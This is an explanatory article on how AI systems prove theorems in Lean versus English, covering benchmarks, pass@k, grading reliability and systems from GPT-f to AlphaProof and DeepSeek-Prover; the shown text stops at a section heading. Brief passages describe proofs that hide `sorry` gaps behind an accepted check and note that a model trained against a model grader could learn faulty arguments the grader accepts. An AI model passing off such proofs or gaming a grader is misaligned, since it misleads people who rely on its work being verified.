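# The performance gap between formal and informal AI mathematical reasoning

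## Formal and informal proofs, and how the gap is measured

AI systems can prove mathematical theorems in two forms. An informal, or natural-language, proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and a human or another AI model must judge whether it is correct. A formal proof is written in a fully defined language, so a program can check every step. Most AI systems write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The formal–informal gap is the difference between the two forms in how many problems a system solves, or in the cost of solving the same problems. The form in which AI systems perform better has changed more than once since the first neural theorem provers, and by late 2026 the best systems often produce both. The apparent size of the gap depends a good deal on how it is measured.

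### Informal proofs and their judges

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof exactly, as a list of statements in which each statement B is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls this definition and knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article with proofs in that form. Mathematicians instead write prose with symbols in it and trust the reader to fill in the missing logical detail. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in their review of the field, *Thinking Machines*, point out that even very rigorous prose leaves out large amounts of the detail that a formal version must contain.

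An informal proof needs a competent reader to check it. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university mathematics, or roughly three quarters of an hour per proof. Because marking takes so long, many researchers give the job to another language model.

### What Lean does

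A Lean user starts with a formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language. The proof goes below it, usually as a series of tactics. A tactic is a command that carries out one step of reasoning, such as substituting an equation or splitting a claim into cases. After each tactic, Lean displays the goal (what remains to be proved) and the available assumptions. A user who has no proof yet can type the placeholder `sorry`, and Lean will accept the file with a warning.

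In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, roughly as "integer" is a type in a programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. Running the tactics builds this object, called the proof term. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks that the term has the type in the theorem's statement. According to The Lean Language Reference, the language's manual, every tactic has to produce a term that the kernel checks, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. Users still have to trust the kernel, but its small size makes that easier. The manual's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter mentions independent re-implementations of the kernel in Rust and in Lean itself, which allow people to check one kernel against another.

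Every proof rests on axioms, and Lean will list them on request. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard ones:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any non-empty type.
- `Quot.sound`: elements that a given relation connects become equal when one passes to the quotient.

The axiom list matters because the editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if that proof relies on an earlier lemma whose own proof is `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals the `sorry`, because Lean treats it as an extra axiom called `sorryAx`. For proofs that might be deceptive, the manual recommends comparator, a tool that checks that a submitted proof proves exactly the trusted statement and uses only the permitted axioms. The manual includes all unreviewed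 AI output in this category.

People rarely prove things in Lean directly from the axioms. They build on definitions and theorems from Mathlib, the main community library. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Mathlib has over two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate courses and some research topics. If Mathlib lacks the definitions a theorem needs, somebody has to write them before an AI system can start proving it. An informal proof doesn't require this step, because readers who know the field already know its definitions.

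Autoformalisation is the machine translation of statements or proofs from natural language into a formal language such as Lean. Taylor uses the word when a language model writes the Lean code with little human input, and uses "semi-autoformalisation" when a person guides the definitions and statements. Translation in the other direction is much easier because, as *AIProver* (2026) explains, a formal statement has every hypothesis written down. An English theorem may leave out assumptions, such as that a ring is commutative or a set is non-empty, and the translating model must recover them. If it guesses wrong, nothing signals the mistake, because the kernel checks the proof of whatever formal statement it receives, not whether that statement matches the intended theorem.

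### One small theorem in both forms

Take the claim that the sum of two even integers is even. An informal proof needs two sentences:

> Let m and n be even, so that m = r + r and n = s + s for some integers r and s. Then m + n = (r + s) + (r + s), which is even.

In Lean, with Mathlib, the same argument looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_two_evens (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
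  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hn
  use r + s
  rw [hr, hs]
  ring
```

The `import` line loads the library. The next two lines are the formal statement. In it, m and n are integers, `hm` and `hn` are names for the assumptions that m and n are even, and the claim after the colon is that m + n is even. Mathlib defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. Everything after `by` is the proof.

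| Line | What it does | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := hm` | Unpacks the evenness of m into a number r and the equation m = r + r, with the name `hr` | Even (m + n) |
| `obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hn` | Does the same for n, with s and `hs` | Even (m + n) |
| `use r + s` | Offers r + s as the number whose double is m + n | m + n = r + s + (r + s) |
| `rw [hr, hs]` | Replaces m by r + r and n by s + s | r + r + (s + s) = r + s + (r + s) |
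| `ring` | Proves the equation by the laws of algebra | none |

The English and Lean proofs match almost clause by clause until the last line. The English proof doesn't justify reordering r + r + s + s, because no reader would question it. Lean requires a justification, and `ring` generates the many small steps. *tech getting started* (2024), a tutorial from the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB), proves the same theorem in six lines and spells out the final rearrangement with named laws of arithmetic. It also shows how the search command `exact?` finds a one-line proof that uses a result already in Mathlib. That line is correct but almost unreadable, which is common in Lean and isn't a problem for a prover, because its proofs aren't judged on style.

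### Partial credit against acceptance

Suppose the writer makes a common beginner's mistake and uses the same letter for both numbers, writing m = r + r and n = r + r. The argument then covers only the case where m and n are equal. A human marker would see a sensible plan and the right definition, and would probably give some of the points. In Lean, `ring` fails because the equation it has to prove is false in general. No complete proof term reaches the kernel, so the attempt receives no credit.

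Olympiad markers grade proofs from 0 to 7, and even experts don't always agree on the mark. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), annotators made 48 flawed solutions by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Solutions with planted errors are probably harder to agree on than a random sample, since few of them are clearly perfect or clearly worthless. Some of the disagreement also comes from how fine the scale is. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% for competitions where markers choose only between right and wrong.

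Lean's kernel is deterministic and gives no partial credit. *MathAdv* (2026), a study of where Lean provers fail, found many attempts that began from a reasonable mathematical idea but failed because a step was missing or the model had invented a plausible-sounding Mathlib lemma. In English, such work can still earn a high mark. Gonzalez and colleagues had experts score English proofs from 0 to 1 and counted 0.9 or more as a pass. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro averaged 0.84, but only 76.8% of its proofs passed. Many proofs, especially in analysis, scored 0.75 because they were well organised and plausible but had one fatal gap, such as a confusion between two kinds of convergence. Comparing an average mark in English with an acceptance rate in Lean therefore overstates performance in English. A fair comparison would count only complete English proofs that earn full or nearly full marks.

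### Counting attempts

AI systems rarely get just one try. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. It came into wide use through research on program writing, where Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. One runs n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the c that succeed, and computes

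pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all the ways of drawing k attempts from the n on record, and the numerator counts the draws that contain only failures. The fraction is thus the chance that k attempts all fail. A benchmark score is the average of the result over all problems.

With n = 10 attempts, c = 2 successes and k = 3, C(8, 3) = 56 of the C(10, 3) = 120 possible draws contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Using the observed success rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − 0.8³ gives 0.49, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimator is biased.

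A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle. In their experiment, Codex-S, a model trained to write Python functions, solved 37.7% of problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples and tests to pick out a working one, it solved 77.5%. When they chose among the 100 without the tests, taking the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

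The kernel checks formal proofs as tests check code. A developer can generate thousands of Lean attempts, discard those that fail and keep one that passes, so pass@k measures how often the system can deliver a correct proof within k attempts. If a system writes 100 English proofs and only one is correct, it still has to identify that one. Its real performance therefore lies between pass@1 and pass@100, depending on how good its judge is.

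### Two definitions of the gap

One measure of the gap is the share of problems a system solves informally minus the share it solves formally, given the same problems and the same budget of money or computing time. The other is the ratio of the budgets needed to reach the same solve rate. If the target is half the problems, for example, the ratio is the budget needed in Lean divided by the budget needed in English.

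These two definitions can give very different impressions of the same system. Suppose that, on a set of equally hard problems, each English attempt has a 50% chance of success, each Lean attempt has a 5% chance, and all attempts use the same amount of compute. With one attempt per problem, the gap is 45 percentage points. But 14 independent Lean attempts have a 51% chance of including a success, because 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.51, and the kernel can identify the correct proof with negligible extra compute. By the other definition, then, formal proof needs 14 times as much compute to match the informal success rate.

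The more useful measure depends on what is scarce. Someone with one hour on one machine cares about the difference in solve rate, while a laboratory with a large budget that must have checked output cares about the compute ratio. The difference shrinks towards zero when a system solves nearly everything in both forms, even though the Lean proofs may still take many times more compute. The ratio is undefined if no amount of searching brings the formal solve rate up to the target. A full comparison would plot solve rate against compute for both forms, so that readers could find the gap at any budget or target solve rate.

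### Four traps in published comparisons

Very few published numbers come from such a clean comparison. More often, people compare an English score from one source with a Lean score from another, which can go wrong in four common ways.

Some benchmarks ask only for final answers, not proofs. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a school competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, so a program can mark it by comparing numbers. Asperti and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got 79.8% on the 2024 papers, and that Kimina-Prover, a model that writes Lean, scored above 80% on miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition-style problems stated in both English and Lean. The two scores are close but measure different things. A solver can reach the right number with a gap in its reasoning or by a lucky guess, while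 Kimina-Prover had to supply complete proofs. The formal task can also be easier in one respect. A Lean theorem has to state what it claims, so the formal version of a "find the value" problem often contains the value, and the prover does not have to find it. Asperti and colleagues warn that accuracy, pass@k and proof success rates are not directly comparable across tasks.

An English-language system reads a problem as its author set it, whereas a Lean prover often starts from a formal statement that someone else prepared, as on the miniF2F benchmark. The formal score therefore doesn't measure translation, which is a hard part of the job. Translation also introduces errors. Users of miniF2F found that some of its Lean statements were wrong or ambiguous, with mistakes in quantifiers or in the range of a variable that can make a problem trivial or impossible. Research groups responded by curating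 their own corrected subsets, so even two Lean scores on "miniF2F" may refer to different problems.

Search budgets can differ enormously. Kimina-Prover's figure is a pass@8192, meaning that a problem counts as solved if the kernel accepts at least one of 8,192 attempts. Budget alone can change a score greatly. In the Python experiments, the same basic Codex model solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. Matching the number of attempts does not make scores fully comparable, because attempts vary in size. An agentic prover writes Lean, reads the checker's errors and revises over many rounds, so one "attempt" may contain hundreds of calls to the checker. An attempt in English may be a single page of text or hours of reasoning. Money, tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) or machine time are better common units than attempts, when the developer discloses them.

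Graders also accept wrong English proofs, which inflates the informal score. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models grade proofs that their experts had already graded. The experts passed 67.7% of them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge of the seven, still accepted 38.0% of the failed proofs. An overall pass rate can hide these errors, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proofs partly offset each other. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, close to the experts' rate, but it accepted 39.6% of the proofs they had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed.

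Newer models still have this problem. Ospanov and colleagues gave model graders the official solution and marking scheme, and some still marked far too generously. In single-pass grading, Kimi-K2.5's marks were too high by an average of 2.2 points out of 7 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.4, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too harsh. The graders agreed less with the experts when given neither the solution nor the scheme, which is the normal situation for a new theorem.

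There is some evidence that model judges can match human experts. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, a model judge put GPT-5's accuracy on graduate-level proofs at 82% and human experts put it at 81%. But GPT-5 was the only model on which the two assessments agreed, and the DeepSeek-V3 case shows that matching totals do not guarantee matching verdicts on individual proofs. In the data from Gonzalez and colleagues, experts failed 32.3% of the proofs and GPT-5.2 Pro, as judge, accepted 38.0% of those, so about 12 points of the 74.1% pass rate it gave came from proofs the experts had rejected. If a judge of that quality marked the English proofs, a ten-point lead for English over Lean could come entirely from the marking.

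## Theorem provers up to AlphaProof's silver medal in 2024

### GPT-f builds proofs one step at a time

Programs that search for formal proofs date from the 1950s. Each step of a proof offers many possible moves, and the number of combinations increases rapidly as the library of known theorems grows. Researchers first used neural networks for narrow tasks, such as predicting which earlier theorems would be useful. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, an OpenAI system in which a language model proposed every step. GPT-f wrote its proofs in Metamath, a formal language older than Lean.

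A Metamath proof has only one kind of step. The prover picks a known theorem and substitutes expressions for its variables so that its conclusion matches the goal. The theorem's hypotheses become the new goals. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, one can use the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Matching the conclusion to the goal makes A equal to 3 + 2 and C equal to 5, but does not determine B. A good choice is 4 + 1, because 4 + 1 = 5 is the definition of 5 and only 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 remains. Older provers were bad at inventing expressions like this, and Polu and Sutskever hoped a language model would be better.

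GPT-f kept a list of open goals. At each turn it took the goal reached by the chain of steps to which the model assigned the highest probability, and sampled 32 possible next steps. A checker discarded the invalid ones, and the rest added new goals to the list. A standard search repeated this 128 times, trying up to 4,096 steps in total. The final test used longer searches and ran 32 of them per theorem. GPT-f proved 56.22% of about 1,000 held-out theorems from the Metamath library, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system.

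Data was the most obvious limit. The Metamath library was one of the largest collections of formal proofs, but it held only about 38,000, which is very little for a language model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did no better than one with 700 million, and Polu and Sutskever suspected that the small training set was one reason. Informal text made up for part of the shortage. The 700-million-parameter model solved 31.6% of the validation theorems when it trained only on formal proofs, and 42.6% when it first trained on web pages, program code, mathematics papers and online answers to mathematical questions.

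Metamath's small proof steps were another problem. A Metamath proof is typically 10 to 20 times as long as the informal text, compared with one to three times in Lean. Adding two 18-digit numbers took an average of 94 steps, and a division of that size took 292, more than GPT-f's longest searches allowed. Lean users can usually settle such a calculation with one tactic. Long proofs also give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that picked the right step 95% of the time would complete 94 steps without an error less than 1% of the time.

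Searching lets a prover recover from mistakes, but the tree of possibilities grows quickly. With 32 options at each step, there are over 33 million five-step paths. GPT-f tried more probable paths first, which tended to keep it near the top of the tree because every extra step made a path less probable. More searching helped, with diminishing returns. GPT-f proved 42.9% of the validation theorems with two searches each and 56.5% with 32.

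Polu and Sutskever partly got around the shortage of data by letting GPT-f learn from its own searches. They ran it on the training theorems, added the proofs it found to the training set, and labelled every goal it had visited as proved or not proved. The model then learned to predict P(g), the probability that it could prove a goal g. If a step left several goals, the search gave them the value

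V = P(g₁) × P(g₂) × … × P(gₙ)

because all of them needed proofs. A step that left one easy goal at 0.9 and one hard goal at 0.2 thus had a value of only 0.18. After two rounds, the 700-million-parameter model's score had risen from 42.6% to 47.2%. Adding the new proofs without the value estimates brought it only to 43.2%, so most of the gain came from knowing where to search.

As Polu and Sutskever noted, this loop resembled the way DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned to play Go. In both cases, a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, and the system can produce its own training data by playing or proving. Unlike a Go program, which can always play another game against a copy of itself, a prover needs a supply of new theorems of suitable difficulty.

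### A shared benchmark and a better search

Scores on library theorems were hard to compare because each formal language had its own library. In 2021 Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Stanislas Polu released miniF2F, a set of 488 problems written in several formal languages. The problems came from school competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and from school and undergraduate courses. With eight attempts per problem, GPT-f proved 29.2% of the test problems in Lean and 1.6% in Metamath. Lean's powerful tactics are the most likely main cause, though some of the difference may come from how the researchers trained each version. The choice of formal language could therefore affect scores as much as the choice of model.

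The next large improvement was in search. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), from researchers at Meta, borrowed more of AlphaZero's method. It used one model to suggest tactics and another to estimate whether a goal was provable. A method from board games is difficult to carry over to theorem proving because a move in Go leads to one new position, while a tactic can leave several goals that all need proofs. For example, a prover can choose any of three promising tactics, but if the one it picks leaves two goals, it must prove both.

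HyperTree Proof Search handled this by choosing a whole partial proof at a time, in three stages:

1. Starting from the theorem, select a tactic for each goal until the partial proof ends in goals that the search has not yet explored.
2. Ask the models for tactics and value estimates at those goals.
3. Pass the new estimates back up to the theorem, so that later searches favour tactics whose goals all look provable.

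GPT-f expanded each goal only once. HyperTree Proof Search repeatedly updated its estimates of earlier choices, and could return to a tactic after the alternatives had scored poorly. Trained on human proofs alone, it proved 65.4% of held-out Metamath theorems. When it also trained on proofs from its own searches, the figure rose to 82.6%. On a Lean version of miniF2F it reached 42%, against a previous best of 31%. The benchmark mixed easier problems with Olympiad ones, so the prover was still far from competing with strong students.

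### Minerva, and the first bridge between the two forms

AI was also improving quickly at informal mathematics. In 2022 Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google introduced Minerva, a large general language model trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It read a problem in English and wrote a worked solution. On MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, its largest version got 33.6% of the answers right with one attempt per problem. When the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, it got 50.3%. The previous best published score was 6.9%.

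MATH grades only the final answer, so these scores can't be compared directly with miniF2F's. Lewkowycz and colleagues read a sample of solutions from a smaller Minerva model and estimated that under 8% of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, though the share was much higher on the hardest problems. They named the lack of an automatic check, which formal proving provides, as a limitation of the approach. Majority voting doesn't solve that problem, because a proof problem has no final answer to count and two valid proofs of the same theorem may have nothing in common.

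Minerva's strengths and weaknesses were nearly the reverse of a formal prover's. It could often see how a solution should go, and it had a huge amount of human writing to learn from, but nobody could rely on the details. Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a method that Albert Jiang, Sean Welleck and colleagues published in late 2022, tried to combine the two. As *FIMO* (2023) explains, it uses an informal proof to break a theorem into easier formal problems:

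- The draft is an informal proof, by a person or a language model.
- The sketch is a translation of that proof into a formal language, with the main claims in place but their justifications missing.
- In the proving stage, conventional automated provers try to fill each gap.

For the theorem about even numbers, the sketch would introduce r and s and claim that m + n = (r + s) + (r + s). An automated prover would then only have to do the algebra. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues worked in Isabelle, a proof assistant with strong automated tools. These tools proved 20.9% of the miniF2F test problems on their own, 39.3% with sketches from human proofs, and 38.9% with sketches from Minerva's proofs.

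Those last two figures are strikingly close, given how unreliable Minerva's reasoning was. An informal draft can contain errors and still be useful if it suggests good intermediate claims, and the checker rejects the attempt if those claims don't lead to a proof. The method also made many attempts per problem, so a bad draft wasted only some computing time. But the sketch had to follow the draft closely, and when the draft skipped too much of the argument, the automated provers could not fill in the missing steps.

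By autumn 2023 these methods had made real progress on ordinary competition problems, but Olympiad problems remained very hard. *FIMO* collected formal statements of problems that countries had proposed for the IMO, and its early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4 gave little sign that AI would soon be able to prove them.

### How AlphaProof learned from its own proofs

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, by Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, described its method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof was trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, and the reward depended on whether Lean accepted the proof. Each part of the system had a precursor in GPT-f or HyperTree Proof Search. The biggest change was the number of problems available for training.

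Those problems came from autoformalisation. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues had shown that a language model could translate competition problems into Isabelle after seeing only a few examples. About a quarter of the translations were perfect. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), later systems reused the pattern this work established, in which a model generates formal candidates from informal material and a checker turns the noisy output into something a prover can learn from. AlphaProof did this on a far larger scale. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that a specially trained version of Gemini, Google's general language model, turned about one million English problems, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, into about 80 million Lean statements.

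Many of these translations must have been wrong, but such errors do little harm in training. If the translation of a problem about positive integers omits the word "positive", the resulting statement may be false, and AlphaProof can then practise by disproving it. If the statement is true, its proof is still valid, even if the result is of no interest to mathematicians. Translation errors matter much more when somebody wants the answer to a particular question, or when they get into a benchmark, as they did with miniF2F.

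The prover was a neural network with about three billion parameters. It was trained first on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on some 300,000 examples in Mathlib to imitate human tactics. Given the current state of a Lean proof, the network proposed tactics, each with a probability. It also estimated the value of the state, meaning how many more tactics the proof would need. Each tactic carried a small penalty in training, which pushed the system toward short proofs.

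A tree search used both outputs. It tried promising tactics in Lean, evaluated the resulting states, and spent more effort on branches with high probability and a short expected distance to the end of the proof. When a tactic split the proof into cases, AlphaProof scored it by the hardest case, so if one case seemed to need three more tactics and another ten, the value reflected the ten. GPT-f had multiplied probabilities instead, so a tactic that left many fairly easy goals could score lower than one that left a single hard goal.

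In the training loop, AlphaProof took a statement from the large collection and searched for a proof or a disproof. If it succeeded, the network trained on the tactics that had worked and on the true number of steps to the end. This improved later searches, so AlphaProof could solve harder problems. Nobody had to write a model solution for any of the 80 million statements. This removed the bottleneck that had limited GPT-f, at least for competition-style problems, because many were available in English.

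For the hardest problems, Google DeepMind added test-time reinforcement learning, in which the system keeps training after it receives the problem it must solve. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas or statements with a similar structure. For a claim about all n, a variant might set n = 2 or drop a condition. AlphaProof then runs its training loop on the variants and the original problem together. Each proof it finds changes the network, so what it learns from easy variants may help it prove harder ones.

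Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues compared test-time training with searching for longer. On past IMO problems outside geometry, the trained network solved about a third with a short search, a little over 40% with a search several hundred times longer, and nearly 60% with test-time training. On PutnamBench, a collection of formal statements from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, the solve rate rose from under a third to more than half. On miniF2F the system solved almost every problem. These results show that test-time training could keep improving the system when longer search alone was bringing only modest gains. They don't show that it was better for the same amount of computation, because it used much more than the long search.

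Jason Rute, a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, had expected something like this. In a Lean community (2024) discussion three days after the announcement, Rute argued that reinforcement learning, though it takes a lot of compute, would be an efficient way to work on one problem for hours or days, because results from one search could be used in others. Rute knew of only one earlier paper that had used it to prove a single theorem.

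### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO has six problems, each worth seven points. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports how two of the company's systems did on that year's problems. AlphaProof worked on algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and AlphaGeometry 2 on geometry.

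| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Neither | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Neither | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |

Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, chair of the problem selection committee, marked the solutions under the competition's rules. They scored 28 out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range. Gold started at 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. AlphaProof's most impressive result was its solution to Problem 6, which only five contestants solved completely.

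A contestant with four complete solutions could have earned the one extra point needed for gold by making a little progress on either combinatorics problem, but AlphaProof's failed searches produced no argument that could earn partial credit.

In other respects, the systems had advantages over the human contestants. People translated all six problems into formal language before the systems began, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem. Gowers mentioned both points in public comments at the time and added that contestants would also have scored higher with that much time.

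Finding the answer was a separate step from proving it. Problem 2, for example, asks for all pairs of positive integers with a certain property, and the only such pair is (1, 1). In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, an online thread that Wieser (2025) opened about the *Nature* article, a reader asked how a formal proof could capture the discovery of that pair, then found the explanation in the article. For Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6, the team used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python code, to generate hundreds of candidate answers, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove.

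The formal entry relied on an informal model to propose candidate answers. The correct answer was among the candidates for all four problems, including Problem 5, which AlphaProof never proved.

In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model suggested extra points or lines for the diagram, and a program worked out what followed using fixed rules of geometry. On Problem 4, the model added a point E that made angle AEB a right angle, which created several pairs of similar triangles. The system finished 19 seconds after receiving the formal problem. Google DeepMind says the system could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first AlphaGeometry. Geometry suits this approach because a fairly small set of rules covers most school-level arguments. The unsolved combinatorics problems have no such set of rules and are often hard to express in Lean.

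### Why formal search looked like the way forward

The result surprised people who knew the field. Gowers called one of the program's constructions "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Pushmeet Kohli, who led Google DeepMind's work on AI for science, told Axios that on such problems "no AI system has ever achieved a high success rate" (*Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz*, 2024).

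Crediting the formal approach was reasonable. Google DeepMind contrasted it with natural-language systems, which had far more data but could "hallucinate plausible but incorrect intermediate reasoning steps". Lean's kernel rejected AlphaProof's faulty proofs during training as well as at the end, so the network never received a reward for an argument that merely looked right. Natural-language systems at the time had no comparable verifier. Their developers could reward correct final answers, which left the reasoning unchecked, or have another model grade the reasoning, in which case the system could learn to write faulty arguments that the grader accepted.

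A related argument was that if Lean can check any number of proofs and a translator can supply any number of problems, more computing power should keep producing a better prover. *alphaproof and the imo*, from lemmata, was sceptical of the system's creativity but accepted the argument about scale. It said AlphaProof "might be easier to scale up" because of the verifier, and noted that game-playing systems trained by reinforcement learning had gone on to make moves that people considered brilliant. For the present, though, it held that "anything that humans would consider creative remains out of reach". Gowers's remark suggests otherwise, at least for the construction he singled out.

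The scaling argument is strongest for problems that resemble the training set. Gemini had a million English competition problems to translate, and most needed only definitions that Mathlib already had. Research mathematics offers fewer ready-made problems and often needs new definitions. Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia, 2025). The analogy with AlphaZero was weaker for research than for the Olympiad because the rules and board in Go stay the same however strong the player becomes.

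AlphaProof's proofs were also hard to follow. In Wieser's thread, the mathematician Timothy Chow pasted one of the published Putnam proofs into a current version of Lean and got an error. Another participant explained that the `field_simp` tactic had changed since AlphaProof generated the proof. The proof was still valid in the version of Lean that the article specified, but it was a dense series of commands without explanation, and anyone trying to repair it would have had little idea of the plan behind it.

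The medal also did not establish whether formal search was better than informal reasoning, which would have required a like-for-like comparison with an English-language system. Google DeepMind had tried a Gemini-based system that read the 2024 problems in English and needed no formal translation, but its announcement gave no score for that system and said only that the results "showed great promise".

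## English-language proofs move ahead in 2025

At the start of 2025, AlphaProof's Lean proofs were still the best olympiad proofs from any AI system, but models that reasoned in English did far better on competition problems that ask only for an answer. By July, English-language models could also write olympiad proofs, and they did so within the contest's time limit. ByteDance's Lean system needed more than three days for the same problems.

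### Lean provers in spring 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to measure the gap in April. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) translated 15 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers into Lean. The company's new Lean prover, also called DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proved 6 of them. Its general language model, DeepSeek-V3, answered 8 correctly in English when the team took the most common answer from 16 responses. Ren and colleagues concluded that the gap between informal and formal reasoning was "substantially narrowing".

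Fifteen problems are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the two models had different tasks. DeepSeek-V3 had to find the answer but didn't have to justify it. The prover was given the correct answer in the formal statement and had to prove it, with up to 512 attempts per problem. With 32 attempts it proved only 4. The team had also left out geometry, combinatorics and counting problems because they can be awkward to express in Lean, so the comparison covered the subjects that suited the prover best. DeepSeek also had a stronger model at mathematics than DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, which had already scored about 80% on the 2024 papers.

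Lean provers had still improved, though. STP, a smaller prover from earlier in the year, proved 1 of the 15 problems with the same 512 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 2 when it wrote Lean straight away and 6 when it first worked through the problem in English. DeepSeek had given the English-first mode extra training, which may explain some of the difference, but much of the formal prover's progress seems to have come from informal reasoning.

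Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, built a much larger test, with 5,560 formal statements that range from school olympiad problems to undergraduate theorems. Language models translated the problems into Lean, and each translation had to pass four checks:

1. Lean had to accept the statement as well formed.
2. Several general-purpose models translated it back into English, and all of them had to agree that it matched the original.
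3. An existing prover tried to prove the statement's negation. If it succeeded, the team discarded the statement.
4. Twelve experts at the level of IMO medalists compared the statement with the original problem.

About 22% of the candidates survived. The experts rejected 28% of the statements that reached them, although several models had unanimously approved every one.

A small version of Kimina-Prover did best on the full set, solving 16.46% of the problems with 32 attempts at each. Larger provers given more attempts would presumably have done better, but the results by subject suggest that miniF2F had made Lean provers look more capable than they were. Goedel-Prover, another open model, solved 17.5% of the school algebra problems, 5.2% of the calculus problems and none in discrete mathematics. Its training data was similarly skewed, with more than two thirds of a sample coming from algebra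 and applied mathematics.

More attempts didn't help much. On a subset of 425 problems, STP went from 48.6% with 32 attempts to 53.2% with 3,200. Yu and colleagues contrast this with informal mathematics, where more sampling brings larger gains, partly because a flawed chain of reasoning can still stumble on the right answer. (Scores on the subset are high because the team chose about half its problems from those that a DeepSeek prover could already solve.)

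They also found that human-written solutions made provers slightly worse. They ran two versions of an older DeepSeek prover in three ways, with 3,200 attempts per problem:

| How the prover worked | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote Lean directly | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Reasoned in English, then wrote Lean | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Did the same, with a human-written solution to follow | 49.2% | 51.2% |

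With human solutions, the first version solved about six fewer problems out of 425 and the second about two fewer, so the effect could easily be noise. Yu and colleagues plausibly suggest that human solutions skip details that Lean's tactics need, but the example they print has a different explanation. The theorem is that no integers x and y satisfy x³ + y⁴ = 7. Without a human solution, the prover found a proof using remainders after division by 13. With one, it followed an outline that used remainders after division by 7, and failed.

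This outline is wrong, though Yu and colleagues describe it as correct but too sketchy for Lean. If x = 3 and y = 1, then x³ + y⁴ = 28, which is divisible by 7, as is 7 itself. Remainders after division by 7 therefore can't rule out a solution, and adding detail would not have turned the outline into a proof. The mistake is easy to miss in English, and Yu and colleagues seem to have missed it.

### Olympiad proofs in English, from under 5% to 83%

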